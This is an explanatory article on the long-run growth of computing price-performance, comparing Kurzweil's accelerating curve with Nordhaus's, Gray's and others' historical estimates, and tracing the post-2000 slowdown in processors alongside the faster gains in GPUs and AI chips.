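# Exponential growth of computing from 1900 to 2100, and how much warning it gives

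## What does the chart of computing from 1900 to 2100 show, and what does it predict?

Over the long run, the amount of calculation that a fixed sum of money can buy has tended to grow exponentially. Most people know this trend through Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, but it began before chips existed. In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900, when the machines were mechanical calculators, and both found growth faster than exponential. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extended the curve to 2100. Horizontal lines on his chart mark the estimated computing power of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains together. The point where the curve crosses each line gives the date at which $1,000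 buys that much computing power.

### How to read the chart

The vertical axis shows calculations per second (cps) per $1,000. This is a measure of price-performance, or speed divided by price, which Kurzweil states in constant dollars to adjust for inflation. A machine's cps is the number of standard operations it performs each second, but authors choose different standard operations. Moravec, for example, counts millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

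The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or about 3.3 doublings. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each year. It makes a straight line on this axis, and its doubling time stays constant. In double exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises exponentially, so the line bends upward and the doubling time shrinks.

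Suppose $1,000 buys 1 cps at the start. If growth is exponential, at tenfold a decade, the same sum buys 10 cps after ten years, then 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, and the doubling time stays at three years. If the growth rate instead doubles every decade, the multipliers for successive decades are 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million, and the sum buys 10 cps after ten years, then 1,000, then 10 million, then 10^15. Both cases give 10 cps after one decade, but after four they differ by a factor of 100 billion.

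### From Moravec's list to Kurzweil's chart

In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) plotted 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. By his account, calculators had become a thousand times faster than hand methods by 1940, and computing power per dollar rose a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. Those figures imply a doubling about every four years before 1940 and every two years from then until 1980. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s.

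Moravec (1998) used the $1,000 figure because he was interested in robots. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, he argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the human brain, 100 million MIPS, but nobody would dedicate a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to doing what an ordinary person can do. Extending the curve, he expected "brains" to reach the $1,000 price in the 2020s.

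Kurzweil published his first version of the chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Ka-Ping Yee redrew it for a talk and tried to fit a straight line to the points, but the best fit still curved slightly upward on the logarithmic scale, as Yee reports in *progress in computational power*. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil described the data as 49 famous machines whose speed per unit cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

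Kurzweil (2002), in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, also divides the century into five technology generations, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The machines plotted on the chart range from the tabulating equipment of the 1890 US census, through the vacuum-tube computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, to the personal computer on which Kurzweil dictated his essay. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, the fifth paradigm, which is why the 2005 book's plot of the past record is titled *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*.

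The chart that runs to 2100 appears three pages later in the book. Its source note, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, lists online chronologies, magazine articles, histories of computing and Moravec's own list of machines. Kurzweil and Moravec drew partly on the same data, so the agreement between their curves is weaker support than it looks.

The shape of the chart also depends on which machines are plotted. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who has kept Kurzweil's chart up to date, plots only the machines with the best price-performance in each period. This leaves out thousands of machines that would fall below the line, including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years, according to steve.blog's *the moores law update for 128 years* (2024). Moravec plotted a wider range of machines, and the range narrowed in the 1990s. He thought competition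 was driving weak machines off the market faster. If a plot includes weak machines early on but only strong ones later, its average rises faster than the best machines improve, which may explain some of the upward bend.

### The fitted curve

Kurzweil's appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives the formula for the curve, with the same constants as his 2001 essay. S stands for cps per $1,000:

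S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the formula's inner power equals 1, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, and $1,000 buys 0.00001 cps, or one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, and the same money buys 2.5 billion cps. The ratio 20.40/6.00 = 3.4 sets the acceleration. The yearly gain, counted in orders of magnitude, is multiplied by 3.4 each century, so it doubles about every 57 years.

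The exponent rises by 0.0734 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) each year. A doubling raises it by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so the doubling time in years is 0.301 divided by the yearly rise.

| Year | cps per $1,000 on the curve | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 0.7 years |
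| 2100 | 2.3 × 10^58 | 0.35 years |

For the milestones, the appendix puts one human brain at 10^16 cps and the human race, at ten billion brains, at 10^26 cps. It gives three dates:

- 10^16 cps for $1,000 around 2023
- 10^16 cps for one cent around 2037
- 10^26 cps for $1,000 around 2049

The formula reproduces all of them. (One cent is a hundred-thousandth of $1,000, so the one-cent date is the year in which $1,000 buys 10^21 cps.) The 2001 essay gives the same three dates even though it rates the brain at 2 × 10^16 cps, because the curve is so steep that a factor of two shifts a date by less than a year. Kurzweil grants that his estimate of the brain could be wrong by orders of magnitude, but says the date would move by only a few years. The appendix mentions 10^19 cps for a simulation that captures every important nonlinearity in every neuron and connection, and the curve reaches that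 level in 2031. A thousandfold error therefore moves the date by less than nine years. On a curve with a constant doubling time of two years, the same error would move it by twenty.

### Record, extrapolation and inference

The chart combines three claims that need different evidence: that price-performance grew as the line shows in the twentieth century, that it will continue to do so, and that enough computing power brings the goals marked on the chart within reach. These are easy to mistake for one claim because a single smooth line runs from 1900 to 2100.

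The historical record is the best-supported part of the chart. The curve rises 14.4 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2000. The values for early machines are open to dispute, but no plausible correction would reduce so large a rise to slow growth.

The extrapolation predicts much more growth, another 49 orders of magnitude by 2100. If computing instead kept doubling every 1.2 years, its pace in 2000, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain in about 2026 rather than 2023, and that of the whole human race in about 2066 rather than 2049. The assumption of double exponential growth therefore matters much more for the later milestone.

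The data also constrain the bend less than any other part of the curve. If we multiply the curve's value for 1950 by 4.5, keep its values for 1900 and 2000, and refit the same kind of formula, the human-race date moves to 2060 and the value for 2100 falls by nearly 16 orders of magnitude. A 4.5-fold error in the figures for a handful of mid-century machines would barely show on the chart.

Shorter horizons suffer from the same trouble. An online post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), fitted its own curve to Kurzweil's plot and got a doubling time of 0.93 years, then compared two forecasts for 2030. Ordinary exponential growth made computing about 10 times cheaper in seven years; the accelerating curve made it roughly 1,000 times cheaper. The author calls both numbers rough, and Kurzweil's published formula gives about 260. Even so, the choice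 between a straight line and a bent one changes a seven-year forecast by more than an order of magnitude. Kurzweil himself has moved toward the straight line. The newer chart from Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), covers 1939 to 2023, and he describes its trend as "roughly straight", with a doubling about every sixteen months. The 2005 formula has it at eleven months by then. (Whether machines met the 2023 milestone depends on which machines and which operations one counts.)

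Kurzweil notes that his figures from 2000 onward assume "neural net connection" calculations, which he considers simpler and at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. By his own conversion, that difference equals about six years of growth. It is unclear where he applies it, because the fitted formula has no step at 2000 and the milestone dates are calculated directly from that formula. Anyone who checks the forecast against ordinary processor speeds should probably allow for those six years.

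The chart contains no data to support the inference from computing power to goals reached. Kurzweil calls sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability and expects the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its design. Moravec ties software progress more closely to hardware, saying that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. In his example, a vision program could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS.

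In Moravec's own history, price-performance rose steeply from 1960 to 1990, but individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he rates as insect level. Spending per machine had fallen as fast as the price of computing, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Once spending stopped falling, the power available to each program climbed past 100 MIPS within a decade, and Moravec writes that machines were "suddenly" reading text and recognizing speech. This fits his view that hardware sets the pace, but it also means that the amount of computing $1,000 buys can be a poor guide, for decades at a time, to how much computing power a particular project has.

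Kurzweil's claim about warning rests on all three steps. On the fitted curve, $1,000 bought a millionth of a human brain's computing power in 2002, after a century of growth. It bought a hundredth in 2016 and all of it by the end of 2022. People who judge a technology by its present level and assume that the recent pace will continue would have dismissed the goal for almost the whole period. Kurzweil argues that a technology usually doubles unnoticed while its level is small, then appears "seemingly out of nowhere". He also holds that anyone who plots the data on a logarithmic scale can see the arrival coming years ahead, and he cites the spread of the Internet as a case. His claim is therefore that accelerating growth gives most people little warning time, which is the interval between when observers first expect a goal to be reached soon and when it is reached.

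## How fast did computing improve before 2000?

Moravec and Kurzweil both took the bend in their curves as a sign that progress had been speeding up since 1900. Nordhaus (2007), an economist at Yale, studied the same century with more machines and a fuller account of costs. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* estimates the speed and cost of 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. His figures are close to theirs for the decades after 1945, but he finds very little growth in the decades before. The shape of the whole curve therefore depends on whose early figures are right.

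### A common unit for clerks and computers

Nordhaus sorts the devices into seven stages:

- hand calculation (the usual method until about 1900)
- mechanical calculators (about 1623 to 1945)
- electromechanical machines (1902–1950)
- relays (1939–1944)
- vacuum tubes (1942–1961)
- transistors (1956–1979)
- microprocessors (from 1971)

The last five correspond roughly to Kurzweil's five technology generations. Nordhaus sets the speed of hand calculation to 1 as the baseline. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two of them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power.

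No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so he uses a chain of measures that overlap in time:

- Up to about 1944, the time a machine takes to add two numbers of a fixed length.
- A formula of Moravec's, which divides the information a machine handles per operation by the average time of an operation: [6 + log2(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]. Word length is the number of binary digits the machine handles at once.
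- For 1944 to 1972, a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. It adds input and output time, and Knight calibrated it to the performance of real machines on real applications.
- From 1944 to the 1980s, MIPS.
- From 1984, benchmark programs. The latest in the study is SPEC2000, a suite of tasks that includes chess, data compression, image recognition and quantum chromodynamics.

Joining two measures requires a machine rated on both. By convention, a minicomputer called the VAX 11-780 rates exactly one MIPS. On Nordhaus's scale, the same machine has about 150 million times the power of hand calculation, so a machine rated at 100 MIPS scores about 15 billion. The later benchmarks also rate each machine against a reference machine, and Nordhaus treats these benchmarks as multiples of one another.

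An error at one link in the chain carries over to every later machine, so errors could add up across an index that spans a factor of a trillion. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague run a small program on a 1.7 GHz Dell personal computer. The Dell did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Moravec's formula converts those times to 470 billion times hand calculation. The chain of measures had given 410 billion, so the two agree to within about 15%.

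The result is reassuring, but the check covers only arithmetic and still relies on the formula. Measured against the guide times of seven and 80 seconds, the Dell's raw speed accounts for a factor of about 46 billion. The remaining factor of ten presumably comes largely from the formula's credit for memory and word length.

Nordhaus estimates the cost of a calculation by adding operating costs to a yearly charge for the machine. The charge is 10% of the machine's price for interest and 10% for depreciation, spread over 2,000 hours of use a year, so a $1,000 machine costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, before operating costs. He grants that these assumptions are too simple for some technologies, but errors of 10 or 20% hardly matter next to gains of this size.

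These figures measure raw calculation, which is only part of what people pay for in a computer. The Shape of Code blog post *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* points out that the method ignores storage, input and output, which make up most of the cost of some systems. Economists often prefer hedonic regression, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature and adjusts the price of the whole machine accordingly. Using this method, the economist Robert Gordon found that the quality-adjusted price of a mainframe fell by a factor of 922 between 1951 and 1983. Nordhaus's rates imply that the cost of calculation fell by a factor of roughly 100,000 over the same years.

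Part of the gap arises because computers came to do much more than compute. Nordhaus notes that in late 2005 an $809 personal computer contained a $218 processor, and the disks, ports and software that made up the rest of the price had probably not become cheaper as fast as the processor had. Kurzweil's chart of cps per $1,000 also measures raw calculation, so comparing the two series is fair, but neither shows how fast computers as a whole became more useful.

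### Two eras and a break

Nordhaus finds that computing became 2 trillion times faster from 1850 to 2006. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 7 trillion after adjusting for inflation, and by a factor of 73 trillion relative to wages. The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range, 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion. Gains of this size average out to a doubling about every three and a half years, but the medians for each period differ widely.

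| Period | Computing power (hand calculation = 1) | Cost of a million units of calculation (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | 1 | 458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | 0.76 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 0.034 |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | 0.00059 |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | 0.000047 |
| 1990–1999 | 40 billion | 2.1 × 10^-8 |
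| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 1.4 × 10^-10 |

(The paper prints $76 for the 1950s, but the growth rates that Nordhaus derives from the same figures require $0.76.)

A million units is the work a clerk does by hand in a million seconds, or 278 hours. The typical machine of 1900–1939 was 18 times as fast as the clerk, but it cut the cost of a calculation only fivefold. Speed rose more than 90-fold in the 1940s, but the first electronic machines were so expensive that the cost of a calculation fell less than fourfold that decade, before falling much further in the next.

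Nordhaus gives growth as natural-log rates, which differ from ordinary percentages. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate. At a log rate of 37% a year, the price of computing falls by 31% each year, a fixed sum buys 45% more computing each year, and price-performance doubles every 1.9 years.

He estimates gains of around 3% a year before the 1940s, a doubling every 23 years, which was probably close to the average for the whole economy. A regression on 235 of the devices gives an even lower figure, with the price of computing falling by 0.6% a year before 1945. The standard error is 1.0 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no fall.

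Nordhaus then applied a Chow test, which checks whether the slope of a trend changes at a given date. The most likely year for the break was 1944, though the test could not distinguish it from neighboring years with much confidence. The cost of a calculation fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980. After 1980 it fell by 64% a year, doubling price-performance every 1.1 years.

Improvement slowed between 1945 and 1985 and then sped up sharply, rather than accelerating steadily as those two averages suggest. The regression gives falls of 45% a year from 1945, 43% from 1955, 36% from 1965 and 22% from 1975, then 74% from 1985 and 61% from 1995. The doubling time lengthened from 1.5 years to 3.2 over the first four decades and then dropped to 0.9 in the fifth. Nordhaus could not determine when or why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

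### Agreement after 1945, disagreement before

The database researcher Jim Gray drew a third version of the curve in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (Gray, 1999). He defined performance as operations per second times bits per operation, and divided it by the price of a system for three years. He saw three periods of growth. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, before transistors took over. It doubled every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year from 1985, when chips with very large numbers of components arrived.

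The table compares the doubling times. The last column extends each author's early rate over the 40 years from 1900 to 1940.

| | Early period | Middle period | Late period | Gain implied for 1900–1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 23 years or longer (before 1945) | 1.9 years (1945–1980) | 1.1 years (after 1980) | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Gray | 7 years (1890–1960) | 2.3 years (1955–1985) | 1 year (from 1985) | 50 times |
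| Moravec | 4 years (1900–1940) | 2 years (1940–1980) | 1.5 years, then 1 | 1,000 times |
| Kurzweil | 3 years (1910–1950) | 2 years (1950–1966) | 1 year (by 2001) | 10,000 times |

The four estimates of the gain barely differ for the middle and late periods, but for the early period the highest is thousands of times the lowest.

The agreement after 1945 would be stronger evidence if the estimates were based on separate data. Gray lists Moravec among his sources. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015), which compares the main datasets, reports that much of the data in the 2001 draft of Nordhaus's paper also came from Moravec, as did much of the data in a widely used series by the engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee. It also identifies one estimate that does not appear to draw directly on Moravec. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) used a separate list of processors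 and found that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years, or doubled every 1.7 years. That is near the pace in the other sources, so the rapid growth since the 1940s is not an artefact of Moravec's data.

AI Impacts calls growth before the 1940s "ambiguous and small". The extended Koh and Magee series grows tenfold every 20 years, which would be a hundredfold from 1900 to 1940. Nordhaus's 2001 draft shows negative growth over the same years, even though the two series share much of their data.

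### Why the early estimates differ

The early figures are based on few machines. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considers only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Published estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three. An error of that size at one end of a 40-year period would change the estimated annual growth rate by nearly three percentage points, as much as all the growth he finds.

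The sources are also thin. One of the main comparisons of hand and machine calculation comes from a 1909 booklet by Burroughs, which sold adding machines. The booklet claims that a clerk who needed nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand could do it in a minute and a half on a Burroughs machine. For the abacus, Nordhaus draws on a 1946 contest in Tokyo. A Japanese champion using an abacus added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best operator in Japan needed 120 seconds on an electric calculator. He infers from this that a champion with an abacus had about four and a half times the power of hand calculation, while the lowest grade of licensed user would have been only about 10% faster than hand calculation. How big an advance a mechanical calculator of the 1930s seems therefore depends in part on the skill of the person it is compared with.

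Many early machines are also hard to rate in calculations per second. The 1890 census tabulator, the first machine on Kurzweil's chart, could only count people by category. In a government test, it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, about one every two seconds. For machines that could add but not multiply, Nordhaus assumes that the operator multiplied by repeated addition, and for machines that only count upward, he sets the memory at one word. Other equally defensible assumptions would move the early points.

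Authors also differ in which machines they plot. Kurzweil's chart, as Jurvetson maintains it, shows only record-setters, while the table above gives medians and the regression uses nearly all the devices. A line through record-setters can rise even when the typical office machine hardly changes. Medians can mislead too. Between the 1970s and the 1980s the median machine became only twice as fast while the cost of a calculation fell twelvefold, probably because small, cheap personal computers entered the sample.

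The choice of machines cannot explain the whole disagreement, though. By Nordhaus's figures, even the best machines before the Second World War were only ten to 100 times as fast as hand calculation. Moravec estimates that calculators were a thousand times faster than hand methods by 1940. The two estimates of speed alone, without considering price, differ by at least a factor of ten.

Some of the difference comes from where each early period ends. Gray's runs to 1960, by which time vacuum-tube computers had been on the market for years. Doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960 multiplies price-performance by about 1,000, but at Nordhaus's rates the years from 1945 to 1960 alone would multiply it by about 760. So the seven-year figure fits a long flat stretch followed by a short steep one nearly as well as it fits steady growth. Kurzweil's early period, 1910 to 1950, runs only five or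 six years past the break. At Nordhaus's rates, those years would multiply price-performance by about ten, while Kurzweil's doubling time implies a factor of 10,000 over the whole period.

How each measure treats labour probably matters as much as any of this. Moravec and Kurzweil count what $1,000 of machine can do, which leaves out the operator's wages. Nordhaus includes them in the cost of a calculation. At the median speed for 1900–1939, a million units took nearly 16 hours, and his figures imply a wage of about $3 an hour in 2006 dollars. If someone sat at the keys throughout, the operator's time cost about $46, or half of the $92 total. A better adding machine at the same price would show clear progress on Moravec's chart, but it could lower the cost of a sum only so far while a person still had to enter every number. Real wages were also rising, so each hour at the keys became more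 expensive. Electronic computers removed this limit because they could carry out a long series of steps with nobody at the keys.

Both ways of counting are legitimate. A business adding up its ledgers in 1930 would have cared about the total cost, while the price of the machine is a better measure of the state of the hardware. But a chart that follows hardware prices back to 1900 leaves out a large part of what calculating cost at the time, and that part fell slowly.

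### One curve, or two lines with a break

Kurzweil's three doubling times fit a double exponential well. Converted to log growth rates, they are 23% a year around 1930 (the middle of his early period), 35% around 1958 and 69% by 2001. The growth rate rises by about 1.5% of its value each year over the first interval and 1.6% over the second, so a single smooth curve can pass through all three points.

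Nordhaus's rates do not fit this pattern. They rise from 3% a year around 1920 to 37% around 1962 and 64% around 1993. The growth rate therefore rose by nearly 6% of its own value each year before 1962, but by less than 2% each year afterwards. Had it kept rising at the earlier pace, price-performance would have been growing about ninefold a year by the early 1990s, but it nearly doubled each year instead.

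Kurzweil's and Nordhaus's figures after 1945 are very similar, so whether the century looks like one smooth curve depends on the early decades. With Kurzweil's estimate for 1910–1950, it looks like a single curve that bends gently upward throughout, while with Nordhaus's it looks like a slow era, a break in the mid-1940s, and a fast era in which the growth rate rose and fell. The postwar figures alone give Kurzweil some support, since the rate after 1980 is well above the rate before it. But his fitted curve has the rate rise smoothly from 31% in 1950 to 57% in 2000, whereas the decade figures fall for 30 years before they jump.

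Loose use of the word "exponential" has made the argument harder to follow. In *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil writes that every calculator and computer since 1890 makes "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart, which would be plain exponential growth rather than the double exponential he describes elsewhere. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser (2014), traces one dispute to this loose usage. Ilkka Tuomi had argued in 2002 and 2003 that computing had not grown exponentially. Kurzweil replied that, if so, two computers he knew well could not have existed: a quarter-MIPS machine from 1967 that cost several million dollars, and a recent 1,000-MIPS machine that cost him $2,000. But Tuomi had used "exponential" in its strict sense, growth at a constant percentage, and had never claimed that growth was linear. Two machines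 35 years apart prove that there was an enormous gain, but they don't show that it was exponential, because curves of many shapes can pass through two points.

Rieber also looked for the data behind a later version of Kurzweil's chart, which covers 1900 to 2010, but could not find the sources or determine whether Kurzweil had adjusted the prices for inflation. Because the general price level rose severalfold over the century, an unadjusted series would show slower growth than an adjusted one.

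The most careful test of the curve's shape is by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They took six measures from the Koh and Magee data, including computing speed and computing speed per dollar, and kept only the machines that set a new record. They then fitted four kinds of curve to the logarithm of each measure:

- a straight line, which is plain exponential growth
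- two straight lines that meet at a break, with the date of the break left to the data
- a double exponential of the kind Kurzweil proposed
- a power function that climbs to infinity at a definite date

The plain exponential failed on all six measures. Nagy and colleagues compared the other three curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two straight lines beat the power function on five of the six measures, and the double exponential did worse than the power function on four of them, but the differences were too small to rank the curves with any confidence. The fitted curves nearly coincide within the historical data but "diverge wildly" beyond it.

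The record shows acceleration over the century as a whole, but not which kind. Further statistical analysis of the same data points would probably not help much, because the early part of the computing series consists of mechanical calculators, and AI Impacts traces most of the series to Moravec. Any errors in his early estimates would carry over into the test.

A reasonable objection to the idea of a break is that the trend could break again, so Nagy and colleagues expect the two-line version to predict poorly unless someone can explain the first break. They also quote Jurvetson's warning that anyone who picks the segments can make the data support almost any conclusion. Nordhaus has a partial answer, since he found 1944 with the test rather than by eye, and the date matches the change from mechanical to electronic machines. A dozen reliable machines are too few to rule out moderate growth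 before then, but the smooth curve requires rapid growth in the decades where the evidence for it is weakest.

Past acceleration helps forecast future acceleration if computing followed a smooth double exponential, but not if there was a break in the trend. The median machine of the 1950s was about 6,600 times as fast as the median machine of 1900–1939. An observer in 1940 who projected growth of 3% a year would have expected a gain of that size to take nearly 300 years.

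## Has the growth kept pace since 2000?

Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, just as the way chips improved was changing. Kurzweil's 2005 curve implied that the doubling time would shorten from 1.2 years in 2000 to 0.9 years in 2023, but it lengthened. Ordinary processors improved quickly until about 2005, more slowly for the next decade, and hardly at all on some measures after that. Much of the growth shifted to graphics and AI chips, whose computing per dollar has doubled roughly every two years.

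### From faster clocks to more cores

Until the early 2000s, shrinking the transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that do the calculating) made the chip faster with little increase in power use. Smaller transistors need less power, so a chip's power use depended on its area rather than on how many transistors it held. This relationship is called Dennard scaling. Together with Moore's law, it let manufacturers double the number of transistors on a chip without making it run hotter.

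After Dennard scaling ended around 2004, heat stopped manufacturers from raising the clock speed, the rate of the pulses that time a chip's operations. They instead used the extra transistors to put several processing units, called cores, on each chip. More cores speed up jobs that can be split into parts that run at the same time, but they do little for jobs whose steps must run in order.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured how this affected the price of computing. They wanted to know whether slower progress in computers could explain the weak productivity growth in many countries since the mid-2000s. They matched scores from the SPEC benchmarks, which Nordhaus had also used, to chip prices. SPEC replaces its test programs every few years, so they linked the versions through machines with scores on both, as Nordhaus had done with his measures.

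SPEC reports separate scores for integer arithmetic (whole numbers) and floating-point arithmetic (numbers with a fractional part). For each, a speed score measures how quickly a machine finishes one task, and a rate score measures how many tasks it completes in a given time. The rate score gives more credit for extra cores.

Coyle and Hampton give their growth rates as base-10 logarithms, whereas Nordhaus used natural ones. Their average of 19.5 for 2000–2005 means that performance per dollar grew by 57% a year (a factor of 10^0.195, or 1.57), not 19.5%. The table converts their results into ordinary percentages.

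| Benchmark score | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Integer, speed | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Floating point, rate | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Floating point, speed | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Average | 57% | 23% | 3% |

(The bottom row converts the average of the four logarithms.) The average doubling time went from 1.5 years to 3.4 and then to 21.

The last of those figures probably overstates the slowdown, because floating-point speed per dollar fell after 2015 and lowered the average. Without that score, the gain for 2015–2022 is about 9% a year, a doubling every eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have raised the price of chips that are good at floating-point work, and that the shortages after 2020 may have raised it further. SPEC scores also come mostly from high-end servers, so buyers of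 home computers may have seen a different trend. Still, all four estimates decline from each period to the next, although the slowdown in integer speed is too small to be statistically certain.

From 2000 to 2022, the cost of computing on ordinary processors fell about a hundredfold. Kurzweil's curve rises about two-millionfold over the same years.

### Graphics chips and AI chips

A graphics processing unit (GPU) takes the many-core approach much further, with large numbers of simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different data. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images. Around 2010, researchers began to use them for machine learning, because a neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, work that splits easily across many cores.

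Companies then designed chips to suit the work. NVIDIA, the dominant manufacturer, added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and Tensor Cores, which multiply small tables of numbers as a unit, in 2017. Each of the first Tensor Cores did 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. Google designed its own AI chip, the TPU, and has offered it to outside users since 2018.

Progress in GPUs slowed less than progress in ordinary processors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collected data on 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. It measured their speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Coyle and Hampton split the same data at 2015 and found gains of about 39% a year before that date and 21% a year after it, which lengthens the doubling time from 2.1 years to 3.7. (They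 don't state the base of the logarithm for GPUs, but base 10 agrees with Epoch AI's overall rate.)

How far GPUs made up for the slowdown elsewhere depends on how much of the world's computing runs on them. Coyle and Hampton had no figures for this, so they calculated a combined index under three assumptions. If the GPU share rose from 1% in 2006 to about 5% in 2022, computing per dollar grew by 4% a year from 2015 to 2022. If the share rose to 50%, it grew by 21% a year. With shares from the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, it grew by 15% a year. Computing could therefore have kept getting much cheaper for a laboratory training neural networks but not for a company running payroll software.

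More recent data show faster growth for AI chips. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling about every 1.7 years. For each quarter, it multiplied each chip's peak speed by the number sold, added up the results for 24 kinds of chip, and divided the total by spending in constant 2025 dollars, so the best-selling chips count the most.

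Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The GB300, the better of the two main Blackwell chips, gives about 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100, the leading chip of the previous generation. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for 79% of spending.

Three years with one major change of generation is a short record for estimating a trend. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, below the fitted 49%. A longer comparison gives some support to the higher figure. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar grew 37-fold over about nine years, or 49% a year.

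*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found slower growth over a longer period, using data on 102 NVIDIA chips from 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every 2.0 years, and by 31% a year for 32-bit arithmetic, doubling every 2.5 years. The paper does not adjust prices for inflation, so the real gains were slightly faster. It also leaves about a third of the chips out of the price analysis, because NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for its best chips and large customers negotiate their own.

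Speed per chip rose by 62% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 51% for 32-bit. Speed per dollar rose more slowly because release prices rose by 15% a year. Power use also rose, from 171 watts for the top chip of 2007 to 1,100 watts for the top chip of 2025. Earlier, under Dennard scaling, buyers got much of their extra speed without paying for more power.

Doubling times of 1.7 to 2.5 years are close to the 1.9 years that Nordhaus found for 1945–1980. Growth at this rate is much slower than the 1.1-year doubling he found after 1980, and it falls even further behind Kurzweil's accelerating curve.

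### What counts as a calculation

Part of the apparent progress in AI chips comes from doing easier arithmetic. A number stored in fewer bits is less precise, but the circuits that handle it are smaller and faster. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations per second. Neural networks can work with imprecise numbers, so chip designers have moved from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and 4.

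The 2024 version of "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a claim that AI computing improved a thousandfold in eight years. The comparison is between 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the P100 and 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on a Blackwell chip. The Blackwell figure also assumes that the chip can skip half of the values because they are zero, which doubles its rated speed. Moving from 16 bits to 4 adds another factor of about four. Removing this combined factor of about eight leaves a gain of around 130-fold, or 84% a year instead of 138%.

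Del Sozzo and colleagues object most strongly to projecting such a trend forward. Chip designers can go from 16 bits to 4 only once, and two more halvings would then leave a single bit per number. Their own 16-bit trend includes one such step, since they use 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016. They argue that this is justified because those chips could handle 16-bit numbers only by imitating them in software. The growth rate of 31% a year for 32-bit arithmetic may still be a safer guide to the underlying pace.

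Supercomputer ratings have the same problem. NVIDIA and the operators of Frontier, an American supercomputer, both quote speeds in exaflops, or billions of billions of floating-point operations per second. But NVIDIA's figure measures 4-bit and 8-bit operations, as VentureBeat points out, while Frontier's measures the 64-bit operations that scientific simulations need.

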